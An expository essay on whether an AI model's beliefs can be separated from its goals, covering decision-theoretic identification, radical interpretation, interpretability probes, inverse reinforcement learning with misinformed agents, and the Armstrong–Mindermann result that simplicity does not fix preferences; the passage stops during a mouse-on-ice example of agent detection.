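# Separating what an AI model believes from what it wants

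## Why one action fits many pairs of beliefs and goals

An agent's action depends on its beliefs, its goals and its decision procedure, which combines the two into a choice and may be flawed. A belief is what the agent takes to be true, or how probable it takes something to be, when it makes choices. A goal is what those choices aim at, and a utility function represents it by giving each outcome a score. Economists and philosophers have long asked how far an observer can infer an agent's beliefs and goals from its action. AI safety researchers now ask the same about AI models, because a model that causes harm through a false belief needs a different remedy from a model that aims at the harm.

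A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella gives rain a probability p. Getting wet would cause discomfort w, and carrying the umbrella causes discomfort c whatever the weather. The expected discomfort of leaving it at home is p × w, so the person carries it when p × w is greater than c.

Ana thinks rain is unlikely (p = 0.1) but hates getting wet (w = 8). Ben expects rain (p = 0.8) but hardly minds getting wet (w = 1). For both of them p × w is 0.8, so each carries an umbrella if the burden of carrying it is less than 0.8 and leaves it behind if the burden is greater. Ana and Ben therefore have the same policy, the rule that gives an agent's action in every situation. An observer who saw their choices for every possible umbrella would learn only that p × w is 0.8. Evidence identifies a quantity when, together with the stated assumptions, it leaves only one possible value for that quantity.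 Here the choices identify the product of p and w, but neither p nor w alone.

Suppose we now tell both of them that rain is certain. Ana carries the umbrella at any cost up to 8, and Ben only at costs up to 1. Each person's new threshold is w, and dividing 0.8 by it gives their original p. Telling them about the rain is an intervention, a deliberate change to an agent's environment, information or internal state made to see how its behavior responds.

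The test assumes that Ana and Ben believe the message, and that the message does not change how much they mind getting wet. If either assumption fails, the observer calculates exact but wrong values and cannot detect the error from the choices alone. Suppose Ana only half trusts the message and moves to p = 0.5. She carries at costs up to 4, so the observer concludes that her w is 4 and that her original p was 0.2. Or suppose the message that rain is certain makes Ben picture a cold downpour, and his w doubles to 2. The observer concludes that his original p was 0.4, half its true value.

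A flawed decision procedure adds a third unknown. Chloe gives rain a probability of 0.64 and has the same w as Ben, 1, but she overweights uncertain dangers by acting on the square root of the probability. The square root of 0.64 is 0.8, so her threshold matches Ben's. The square root of 1 is 1, so their thresholds also match when both hear that rain is certain, which is the test that distinguished Ana from Ben. Edward Elliott gives the general method in an undated draft, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. One can distort the agent's probabilities in any way that keeps their order and leaves 0 and 1 in place, then choose a decision rule that undoes the distortion, and every preference stays the same.

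The observer could try an intermediate message, a 25% chance of rain. Ben would then carry up to 0.25 and Chloe up to 0.5. But a person with a sound decision procedure who distrusted the forecast, and took 25% to mean 50%, would do exactly what Chloe does. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either, because there is a proof that simplicity does not single out a goal.

### The rescaling result

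The trouble is not special to umbrellas. Let s stand for a state of the world, such as rain or dry weather, and a for an action. An agent with probabilities p(s) and utilities u(s,a) ranks actions by expected utility, the sum over all states of p(s) × u(s,a). Now pick any positive number k(s) for each state and define

p′(s) = p(s) k(s) / Z and u′(s,a) = u(s,a) / k(s),

where Z is the sum of p(s) k(s) over all states, so that the new probabilities add up to one. In the product p′(s) × u′(s,a) the two k(s) cancel, and what remains is p(s) × u(s,a) / Z. Every action's expected utility has shrunk or grown by the same positive factor, so every ranking of actions is unchanged. Since the k(s) are free, p′ can be any probabilities at all that give zero to the same states as p. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, draws the consequence: an observer who knew an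 agent's complete preferences over such options still could not tell which probabilities were the agent's own. Economists call this the identification problem.

Applying the result to Ana, with k set to 8 for rain and 2/9 for dry weather, turns her into Dora, who gives rain a probability of 0.8 and whose cost of getting wet is 1, like Ben's. Unlike Ben, Dora has a carrying cost that depends on the weather. It is c/8 when it rains and 4.5c when it stays dry, which averages out to c. If Dora learns that rain is certain, she compares 1 with c/8, so she carries the umbrella for any c up to 8, as Ana does. The test therefore also requires the assumption that carrying costs the same in rain and in dry weather. Without it, the observer cannot tell a belief of 0.1 from a belief of 0.8.

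Ordinary evidence does not separate Ana from Dora. If a dark cloud doubles the odds of rain for both women, the k(s) cancel as before and both thresholds move to about 1.45. A known chance that replaces their own estimates does separate them. If both are told that a fair coin will decide between rain and dry weather, and they believe it, Ana carries at costs up to 4 and Dora only up to about 0.22.

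Drèze (2018) works out how much variation of this kind an observer needs, using the example of a sailor about to cross the Atlantic. The sailor may meet no storm, a storm that causes minor damage, or a storm that breaks the mast. Taking on a volunteer crew changes how likely a storm is to break the mast, but not the odds of a storm. Waiting for tomorrow's forecast changes the odds of a storm. An observer needs both options to identify the sailor's probabilities and utilities, because only then do the probabilities vary in as many independent ways as there are outcomes. The result requires that taking on the crew does not change the sailor's preferences within each outcome, and that the forecast comes with agreed probabilities. Drèze grants that few real situations will meet all the conditions.

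People like Dora, whose costs depend on the state of the world, are not rare. Tsakas describes a woman whose husband is paralyzed and who privately gives him a 10% chance of recovery. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it. An observer who assumes that money means the same to her either way concludes that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. The observer is wrong because she values a dollar 81 times as much if he recovers and can share it. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines an election expert who expects a candidate to win but loathes him so much that no payoff would matter to her if he did. She will put no money on his victory, so anyone who copies her bets will bet against the candidate she expects to win.

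All the rescaled pairs predict the same choices as long as the beliefs stay fixed or shift in step, as they did with the dark cloud. Some decision theorists have replied that the differences between the pairs therefore don't matter. But they do matter when the beliefs change in other ways, and to anyone who wants the expert's opinion for its own sake. Leonard Savage, whose theory of choice avoids the problem by assuming that utility is independent of the state, admitted to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious and that he would live with it "until something better comes along".

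### Rationality as a constraint

Philosophers met the same difficulty when they asked how one person understands another. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, describes a simple preference as the result of two unknowns, degree of belief and strength of desire, so an observer who knows one can infer the other from a person's choices. His program of radical interpretation tries to infer what a speaker believes, wants and means from behavior, without assuming any of the three at the start.

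For belief and desire, he uses a method from Frank Ramsey. It starts by finding a proposition that the agent considers exactly as likely as its negation, and which therefore has a probability of one half. The agent treats a proposition this way if it prefers one prize to another but does not care which prize it gets if the proposition is true and which it gets if the proposition is false. The agent's choices among bets on that proposition then show how much it values everything else, and once those values are known, its choices among further bets give the remaining probabilities.

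Ramsey's method works only if the agent's preferences form a rational pattern. Davidson considers this requirement essential, since an interpreter who cannot find a largely coherent pattern has no grounds for ascribing beliefs at all. The requirement would exclude Chloe's square roots, or at least count against them, but it cannot distinguish Ana from Dora because both are perfectly rational. To separate them, the method also needs a proposition in which the agent has no stake.

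In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes taking the intentional stance toward a system, which means treating it as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predicting that it will act on them. On his view, a system has a belief if that belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts its behavior. He notes that a lectern's behavior fits the story that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. But this story doesn't help us predict anything we didn't already know, so it gives us no reason to credit the lectern with beliefs.

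Dennett's rule for ascribing beliefs is to credit an agent with the relevant truths that its experience has made available. If Ana and Ben have read the same forecast, the rule gives them the same p, so the whole difference between them has to lie in w. This is a sensible default for people who have the same information, but it goes wrong for agents that had the information and failed to take it in, which are exactly the agents that cause worry.

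He accepts that two rival interpretations may be about equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct, but he thinks this hardly ever matters in practice for human beings. The state of a bare thermostat could just as well be about the water level in a tank as the temperature of a room. As the device gains eyes, some knowledge of geography and a choice of fuel suppliers, fewer and fewer interpretations fit. This argument is plausible for what a state is about, but weaker for the split between probability and utility, because the rescaling works for any number of states and actions. More behavior helps only when it includes situations in which the probabilities change in ways the observer can determine independently.

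### Evidence from inside a model

An observer can study an AI model's internal computation as well as its behavior. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes a "thought logging" system that would use computational facts about a model to produce a running list of its attitudes, including its goals and the probabilities it assigns. For a chess program, the log might record, in order, the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. Chalmers argues that we need to know a model's attitudes as well as which concepts are active inside it. A model that represents a war may believe that the war has broken out or may have it as a goal, and the two call for very different responses.

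Chalmers contrasts Davidson, whose interpreter sees only behavior, with the philosopher David Lewis, whose interpreter may use every physical fact about the person. Developers can record nearly all such facts about a neural network, though nobody has them for a human brain.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, objects to the plan to log an agent's attitudes. If the interpretation that best makes sense of an agent's behavior and internal organization determines its attitudes, several incompatible interpretations may do equally well. There would then be no single correct log, and the entries would reflect the choices of whoever built the logger. The abstract concludes that defenders of logging must either give up this view of attitudes or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

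The rescaling result proves the objection right about choices, since Ana's log and Dora's would fit the same record. Facts about the model's internals could show which log is correct, but only if the model computes something like a probability and something like a cost as separate quantities. A network trained on umbrella decisions might instead store the single number 0.8 and compare each c with it. It would behave like Ana and Ben, but a logged belief about rain would not correspond to anything the network computes. Whether training produces separate quantities or a single threshold is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by model and task.

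Any method for reading a network's internals starts with its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from those numbers, such as whether the input describes rain. Most probes give a score, which researchers often grade by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to two inputs that describe rain, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two that describe dry weather. The rainy input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a rainy and a dry input, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means a perfectly reversed ranking.

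A high AUROC shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the network uses it, and a belief, in the sense that matters here, guides choices. Researchers therefore combine probes with interventions on the activations. In a 2023 experiment that Chalmers discusses, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to identify from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. When they altered the activations so that a black tile read as white, the network's moves changed to suit a white tile. This is much better evidence that the network has a belief about the board than the probes' accuracy alone.

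Goals are harder to read with probes than beliefs are. Training a probe needs examples with known answers. Anyone can check where the tiles are, but labeling examples by the model's goal requires already knowing the goal. Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes to goals without independent information about those goals.

Davidson's remark about the two unknowns suggests a way around this, which is to read the belief from the activations, observe the choices, and solve for the goal. If a probe put Ana's p at 0.1, her threshold of 0.8 would give a w of 8. Any error in the reading would also distort the inferred w, so a probe that reported 0.2 would halve it to 4. The calculation also assumes that carrying is equally burdensome for Ana in any weather and that her decision procedure is sound.

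## Inferring a walker's preferences when the walker may be misinformed

An observer can learn more about an agent from a sequence of actions than from a single choice. For example, a person's route through a town shows which restaurants they passed and what they had just seen before turning around. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer an agent's reward function from such behavior. Most assume that the agent knows the relevant facts. A few infer the agent's beliefs and goals together, and their standard test case is a person looking for lunch.

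### One walk, several explanations

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a hypothetical small town with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice sets off along the shortest path to the cafe, but when she reaches the farther donut branch, she goes in and eats there. Her walk makes little sense if she simply wanted to eat at the cafe, or if she simply wanted a donut, since the other branch was closer. She may prefer the farther branch, she may not know that the nearer one is open, or she may have meant to eat at the cafe and given in to temptation on the way.

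Evans and colleagues model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient the agent is. If k = 1 and each step is a day, the agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which it values at only $55, but it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

Suppose a donut is worth 10 to Alice, and the nearer branch is 2 steps from her starting point, the farther branch 3 steps and the cafe 5 steps. At the start, the nearer donut is worth 10/3 and a cafe meal of value u is worth u/6, so she heads for the cafe if u is above 20. At the farther branch, the donut there is worth 10 and the cafe meal, now 2 steps away, is worth u/3, so she gives in if u is below 30. Temptation therefore explains her walk only if u is between 20 and 30.

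Alice does not foresee that she will give in to the temptation of the donuts. Beth has similar preferences but foresees that she would give in, so she avoids the donuts by taking a longer route to the cafe. Her route leads past the noodle shop, which is closed, so an observer might conclude that she wanted noodles and falsely believed the shop was open.

The method of Evans and colleagues treats an agent as a bundle of settings: its beliefs about what is open, the utility of each restaurant, its impatience, whether it foresees that impatience, and how much random noise enters its choices. For each bundle θ, a program calculates how likely such an agent would be to take the observed walk. Bayes' rule then gives

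P(θ | walk) ∝ P(walk | θ) × P(θ),

where P(θ) is the probability of the bundle before the walk, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

A small example shows how an observer can infer beliefs and preferences jointly. Suppose the observer starts with four equally likely versions of Beth, who either believes the noodle shop is open or believes it is closed, and either likes noodles best or does not. The Beth who likes noodles best and believes the shop is open takes the long route with probability 0.9. The other three take it with probability 0.1. After seeing Beth take the long route, the observer gives the first version a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 0.75, and each of the others about 0.08. The probability that Beth likes noodles best has risen from 50% to 83%. If the observer then learns that Beth knew the shop was closed, it falls back to 50%, because a Beth who knows this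 is equally likely to take the long route whether or not she likes noodles best.

Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the same walks. In one experiment, 120 participants learned that the walker had accurate knowledge and had chosen the cafe on two earlier occasions. They rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. In another, participants received no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. This time, false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation in both the participants' answers and the model's calculations. Temptation ranks lower in the calculations because it explains the walk only within a narrow range of utilities, like the range from 20 to 30 above. The walks were nearly the same in both experiments, so the difference in results came mostly from the background information about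 the walker's knowledge and habits.

A third experiment showed 50 people three walks by one agent, who ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, by the long route. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54% of the participants agreed. The first figure is a degree of confidence, while the second is a share of people, with a margin of error of 7 points either way that includes an even split. Still, neither the model nor most participants judged the agent's preference just by counting meals. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the trip to the cafe as noise.

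Alice and Beth are only paths on a map, so they have no real preferences to check the model's inferences against. The experiments instead test whether those inferences match people's, and people may make the same mistakes as the model. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgment is a priority for later work.

### A detour to look

Some walks are more informative than Alice's because the observer can see what the walker finds out. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a student who leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. Three trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) share two parking spots, and a spot may be empty. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, rounds the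 building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one.

His return shows that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese, since by then he knows where both trucks are. He must have made the detour hoping to find the Mexican truck, which never appears in the scene, because he would not have gone out of his way for the Lebanese truck or an empty spot. He must therefore like Mexican food better than Korean. Sixteen participants drew the same conclusions, rating his desire for Mexican food highest and for Lebanese food lowest, and judging that he had probably believed the Mexican truck was in the far spot.

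Baker and colleagues turn this reasoning into a formula. For a single step it reads

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S).

Here A is the student's action, D his desires, S the situation and P what he perceives. B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after he perceives it, and B is the pair. Pr(P | S) is the chance that he sees a given thing from where he stands, Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) describes how he updates his beliefs, and Pr(A | B₁, D) describes how he acts on his beliefs and desires. The last factor is the observer's starting opinion.

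Separating belief from desire depends on Pr(P | S). The model assumes that the student notices anything in his line of sight. If he was looking at his phone and missed the Lebanese truck, his return would not show that he prefers Korean food, and the rest of the argument would fail.

Baker and colleagues also built TrueBelief, a version of their model in which the student always knows where the trucks are. A student who already knew that the Lebanese truck was behind the building would have no reason to walk there and back, however they ranked the three trucks, so TrueBelief can only treat the detour as an error. They found that the full model closely matched people's ratings across many scenarios, but that TrueBelief could not reproduce people's joint judgments of beliefs and desires.

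Even so, the detour is better evidence of the order of the student's preferences than of their strength. Let q be his probability that the Mexican truck is there, and g how much more he values a Mexican lunch than a Korean one. He goes to look when q × g exceeds the extra walking he expects. A student who doubts the truck is there but much prefers Mexican food (q = 0.1, g = 20) has the same product as one who thinks it probably is there but only slightly prefers Mexican food (q = 0.8, g = 2.5), just as Ana and Ben had the same product in the umbrella example. The model chooses between these explanations using its starting probabilities, which Baker and colleagues made roughly uniform. It also excludes the rescaled rivals because it assumes that the value of a lunch and the penalty for a step don't depend on where the trucks are parked.

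### How standard IRL works

Standard IRL makes the assumption that TrueBelief makes, in a more general form. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the method alongside a closely related one from economics. Both describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states s and a set of actions a;
- a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s;
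- transition probabilities p(s′|s,a), which give the chance that the action leads to state s′;
- a discount factor β between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step the agent has to wait.

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), with the sum taken over all next states s′.

The agent usually picks actions with high values, but not always:

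π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ), with the sum taken over all actions a′.

The policy π(a|s) is the probability of choosing a in state s, and σ sets the amount of noise. As σ approaches zero, the agent always takes the best action. The value of a state, V(s), is σ times the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. Economists attribute the noise to influences the agent can see but the observer cannot, while machine learning researchers usually treat it as randomness in the policy.

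To fit the reward, a researcher writes it as a function with adjustable parameters and guesses their values. A computer solves the equations for Q and V and works out the policy. It then calculates the likelihood by multiplying the probabilities that the policy gives to the observed actions. The researcher, or more often an algorithm, adjusts the parameters and repeats the calculation until the likelihood stops rising.

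The agent's beliefs enter through the transition probabilities, p(s′|s,a). The agent chooses based on the probabilities it believes, but researchers usually estimate p from what actually happened. This assumes that the agent's beliefs match the actual probabilities, which economists call rational expectations.

Suppose a student walks past the Korean truck to check the far spot on 73% of days, and σ is 1. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so Q must be 1 higher for walking on than for stopping. Suppose also that a Korean lunch is worth 0, walking takes no effort and β is 0.9. If a Mexican lunch is worth r and the student expects to find one with probability p, then 0.9 × p × r = 1. The Mexican truck in fact comes one day in ten, so standard IRL sets p to 0.1 and infers that r is 11.1. But if the student wrongly thinks it comes every other day, p is 0.5 and r is only 2.2. In that case,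 standard IRL fits his behavior perfectly but overestimates how much he likes Mexican food, because it attributes the effect of his false belief to his preferences.

Some newer methods, called model-free, learn directly from records of which state followed which action, without estimating p. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume rational expectations, because they use the recorded transitions in place of the ones the agent expected.

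IRL is still useful. Rawat and Rust describe a system that Google Maps researchers trained on 110 million trips, which improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. For that purpose, it may matter little whether drivers avoid a road because they dislike it or because they wrongly think it is slow. But the difference is very important for predicting what they will do when they learn that the road isn't slow.

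Behavior alone does not determine the rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor that produce it. With two states and two actions, a policy consists of two numbers, the probability of the first action in each state. Those numbers depend on four rewards, four independent transition probabilities and a discount factor. Even if the observer knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor, two numbers cannot determine four rewards. The usual solution is to assume the reward of one action in each state, as the example did by setting the reward of a Korean lunch to 0. If that assumption is wrong, the model still fits the observed behavior perfectly, but its predictions about changed circumstances may be wrong.

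Rawat and Rust give an extreme example of an unrestricted reward. Set σ to 1 and let

r(s,a) = log π(a|s),

so that the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. Suppose V is zero in every state. Then Q equals r, and the sum of exp(Q) over all actions is the sum of their probabilities, which is 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so V is indeed zero, and the formula for the policy returns exactly π. The transition probabilities have dropped out. This reward fits any policy that gives every action some chance, whatever the agent believes about the world.

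For the student, it assigns a reward of −0.31 to walking on and −1.31 to stopping. Under this reward, he likes walking around the building, and would still make the detour on 73% of days if he learned that the Mexican truck had gone out of business.

An observer could discover the error by watching him after such a change. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing an agent in two environments with sufficiently different transitions identifies its reward up to a constant. But this works only if the agent knows about the difference. If nobody has told the student that the truck is gone, his unchanged behavior reflects an outdated belief, and an observer who assumes he knows will conclude that he enjoys the walk.

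### Assuming the reward to recover the beliefs

An observer who knows the reward can also run the calculation in the other direction and infer something about the beliefs from the choices. Rust and three co-authors tried this with professional tennis players in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024). A server aims to the receiver's left, right or body, and the rules of tennis suggest a reward of 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. The researchers asked which beliefs would make a player's actual serves the best way to earn that reward. These beliefs concern the chance that a serve in each direction lands in, and the chance of then winning the rally. The researchers compared the inferred beliefs with the chances they estimated from match records.

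Under this assumption, most players appear too pessimistic. Rafael Nadal won 79% of his service games against Roger Federer in the hard-court data, but the beliefs that would justify his serves imply he expected to win only 64%.

The result depends on the assumed reward. Anderson and colleagues also modeled a server who cares only about winning the current point. Under that assumption, Nadal's inferred beliefs imply that he would win 81% of his games, close to the actual figure. They then compared models for ten pairings of elite players, using a standard statistical criterion that rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. The best model was a server trying to win the point in four pairings, one who considers only the current serve in three, and one trying to win the game in only one. In the remaining two, a descriptive model with no goal did best. So the same serves could come from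 a pessimistic player who wants to win the game or from a more realistic one who considers only the current point. Few situations that AI researchers care about will have a better-known reward than tennis, where the rules are unusually clear about what counts as winning.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players' main problem is mistaken beliefs, not an inability to optimize, because a server with accurate beliefs who planned only one point ahead would do almost as well as one who planned the whole game. They calculate that the best strategy would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to about 92% if Djokovic did not adapt.

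A reviewer objected that players know things the data do not contain, such as how tired they are. Anderson and colleagues reply that their improved strategies use only public information and would still win more often on average. This is a good defense of the claim that the players serve badly, but a weaker one of the beliefs the method attributes to them, since a player who avoids serving in one direction because of a sore shoulder may be right to do so.

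### Why the simplest explanation does not single out the goal

All of these methods assume a decision procedure, usually one that maximizes reward with some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They give the observer complete knowledge of an agent's policy, so further observation of its behavior could not help. The observer then has to split the policy into a reward function R and a planner d, their name for the decision procedure. A planner maps any reward function R to a policy d(R). The planner contains everything that determines how the agent's goal leads to its actions, including its biases and false beliefs.

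Their Theorem 1 has two parts. First, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner d such that d(R) = π, so a complete record of behavior rules out no reward function. To prove this, let d ignore the reward and always output π. Second, for every planner d and every policy π that d can produce, there is a reward function R such that d(R) = π. This follows from what it means for d to be able to produce π.

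Alice's walk is an example with two states. She heads for the cafe when she is far from the donut store, and chooses donuts when she is next to the store. All five pairs in the table produce this policy. The middle columns give the reward for choosing the cafe or donuts in each state.

| Planner | Far: cafe | Far: donuts | Next to store: cafe | Next to store: donuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the policy whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
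| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Tempted: takes the highest when far, the lowest when next to the store | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tempted, reversed: takes the lowest when far, the highest when next to the store | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. The indifferent Alice wants nothing. The greedy Alice wants whatever she is doing and never makes a mistake. The anti-greedy Alice hates everything she does and is always mistaken. The tempted Alice, who prefers the cafe but gives in when donuts are close, is the one most people would recognize. The reversed version of her prefers donuts everywhere but irrationally sets out for the cafe, and she acts on her preference only at the donut store.

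Acting on the wrong pair can do harm. An assistant that served the reversed Alice would steer the real one toward donuts. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy. For any policy the assistant might follow, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret. Alice's behavior rules out no reward function, so the assistant cannot rule out that this one is hers.

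When several theories fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest. The formal version of this rule measures an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs more probability before there is any evidence.

The argument that favoring simpler pairs does not help has two steps. First, applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits produces the policy, so a few added instructions turn a program for the pair into a program for the policy. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy. Second, a few added instructions turn a program for the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. The greedy pair, for instance, needs only a rule that gives a reward of 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for any other, and an instruction to choose the action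 with the highest reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest pairs that fit.

Reversing the reward is even simpler. Putting a minus sign on both the planner and the reward turns any pair into its reverse, so both pairs have nearly the same complexity. A small difference could still matter, because under the usual prior each extra bit of program halves the probability, and a difference of ten bits would mean odds of about a thousand to one. But nothing guarantees that the real pair is the shorter one, since a command to pick the smallest number is about as long as a command to pick the largest.

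Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove that a plausible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a realistic account of a person has to state the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such differences. They add that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about which choices are rational. Separating biases from preferences therefore requires information that the behavior does not contain.

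### Does the programming language matter?

The length of a program depends on the language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their informal theorem is false in some languages. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true description of Alice and every other pair takes a million symbols. A simplicity prior in that language would favor the right answer, but only because the language's inventor already knew it. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

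They therefore restrict the result to languages in which the basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or flipping a sign, add at most a small number of bits, c. This restriction is mild, and ordinary programming languages easily meet it, but it affects the two halves of the argument differently. In a language with short words for hunger, habit and temptation, the tempted Alice might have a program as short as any other, and the conjecture would then fail. The degenerate pairs would still come within c bits of the minimum, because the language can still build them from the policy, and the reversed Alice would still come within c bits of the real one. Such a language could make the right answer one of the simplest, but it could not rule out the wrong ones without making simple operations take many more bits.

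Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. If simplicity is measured by running time, the indifferent pair takes about as long as the policy itself, and the greedy and anti-greedy pairs can be almost as fast if the planner can read the reward's source code. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not all mixtures of them. An agent can be indifferent in some states and greedy in others, and such mixtures can divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

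### Assumptions that behavior cannot supply

People routinely judge what others want and when others are acting foolishly, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. These "normative assumptions" concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann propose finding a small set of them and building it into the method. Evans and colleagues had in effect done this. Their agents may be impatient, misinformed or noisy, but none of them systematically seeks what it dislikes, which rules out the reversed Alice.

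A later approach, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe as a promising first attempt, learns more of the planner from data. It starts with a planner that is rational apart from noise and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. The starting point acts as a normative assumption because it places the search much closer to a tempted Alice than to a reversed one.

Another possibility is to look at how the agent computes its choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has a strong hand and calls the bet of an opponent who has been playing very confidently. She may want money and expect to win, judging by her cards. Or she may want to flatter her opponent with a big win and expect to lose, judging by his confidence. Her goals and beliefs are opposite in the two cases, but in both she is rational and makes the same move. She computes that move differently, however.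 In the first case, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the second, she estimates it from her opponent's behavior and calls if it is below one half.

Reading the program would settle the matter if the quantity labeled as the chance of winning really is that. The variable names in a program written by a person are at least a clue, but a brain or a neural network has no such labels, so someone has to establish what each internal quantity stands for.

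The general problem was still largely open in August 2026, when Rawat and Rust published their survey. They found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of agents with limited rationality, or on telling whether such agents fail because they cannot optimize or because their beliefs are wrong. Besides the tennis study, they cite a 2025 paper by Mu and colleagues, who traced participants' mistakes in laboratory experiments to beliefs that departed from Bayes' rule.

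Other recent work fixes part of the reward by assumption. In a 2026 study of serial fiction readers, Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang set the reward for quitting a story to zero to separate enjoyment of a chapter from anticipation of later ones. Van der Laan and colleagues (2026) showed that it is enough to know one policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. Neither assumption corrects for false beliefs about what comes next. Lee and colleagues use the recorded transitions, so a reader who wrongly expects a weak next chapter looks like one who cares less about the story.

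A more modest approach is to accept that several rewards fit and look for predictions on which they agree. Rawat and Rust cite van der Laan and colleagues and a 2021 paper by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues for proofs that such predictions exist. The student with the food trucks, for example, may value a Mexican lunch at 11.1 and have the schedule right, or value it at 2.2 and think the truck comes every other day. Suppose he is offered a bonus worth 1 for buying at the Korean truck without looking around the corner first. Both accounts predict that he will now make the detour on half of all days, because the bonus exactly cancels the advantage of walking on. But their predictions differ if he learns that the Mexican truck will come every day from now on. He will practically always make the detour if he had the schedule right, and on 88% of days if he had it wrong.

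## Detecting agents by changing the world they act in

The two accounts of the student at the food trucks fit the same walks but made different predictions once the truck's schedule changed. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use such changes to test for agency. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent, because it would choose other prices if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

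### A mouse on ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it lands on the side it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

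and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese and knows these odds goes right. If an experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, the two figures swap and the mouse should go left. They also swap if the cheese stays where it was and the ice gets so bad that the mouse lands on the wrong side three times in four.

Kenton and colleagues describe the scene with three variables: the mouse's choice, its position after the move, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for the position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be. Lifting the mouse onto the left square once changes its position but no mechanism. Changing the ice for all future trials changes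 the mechanism for its position, and the mouse can find out and adapt.

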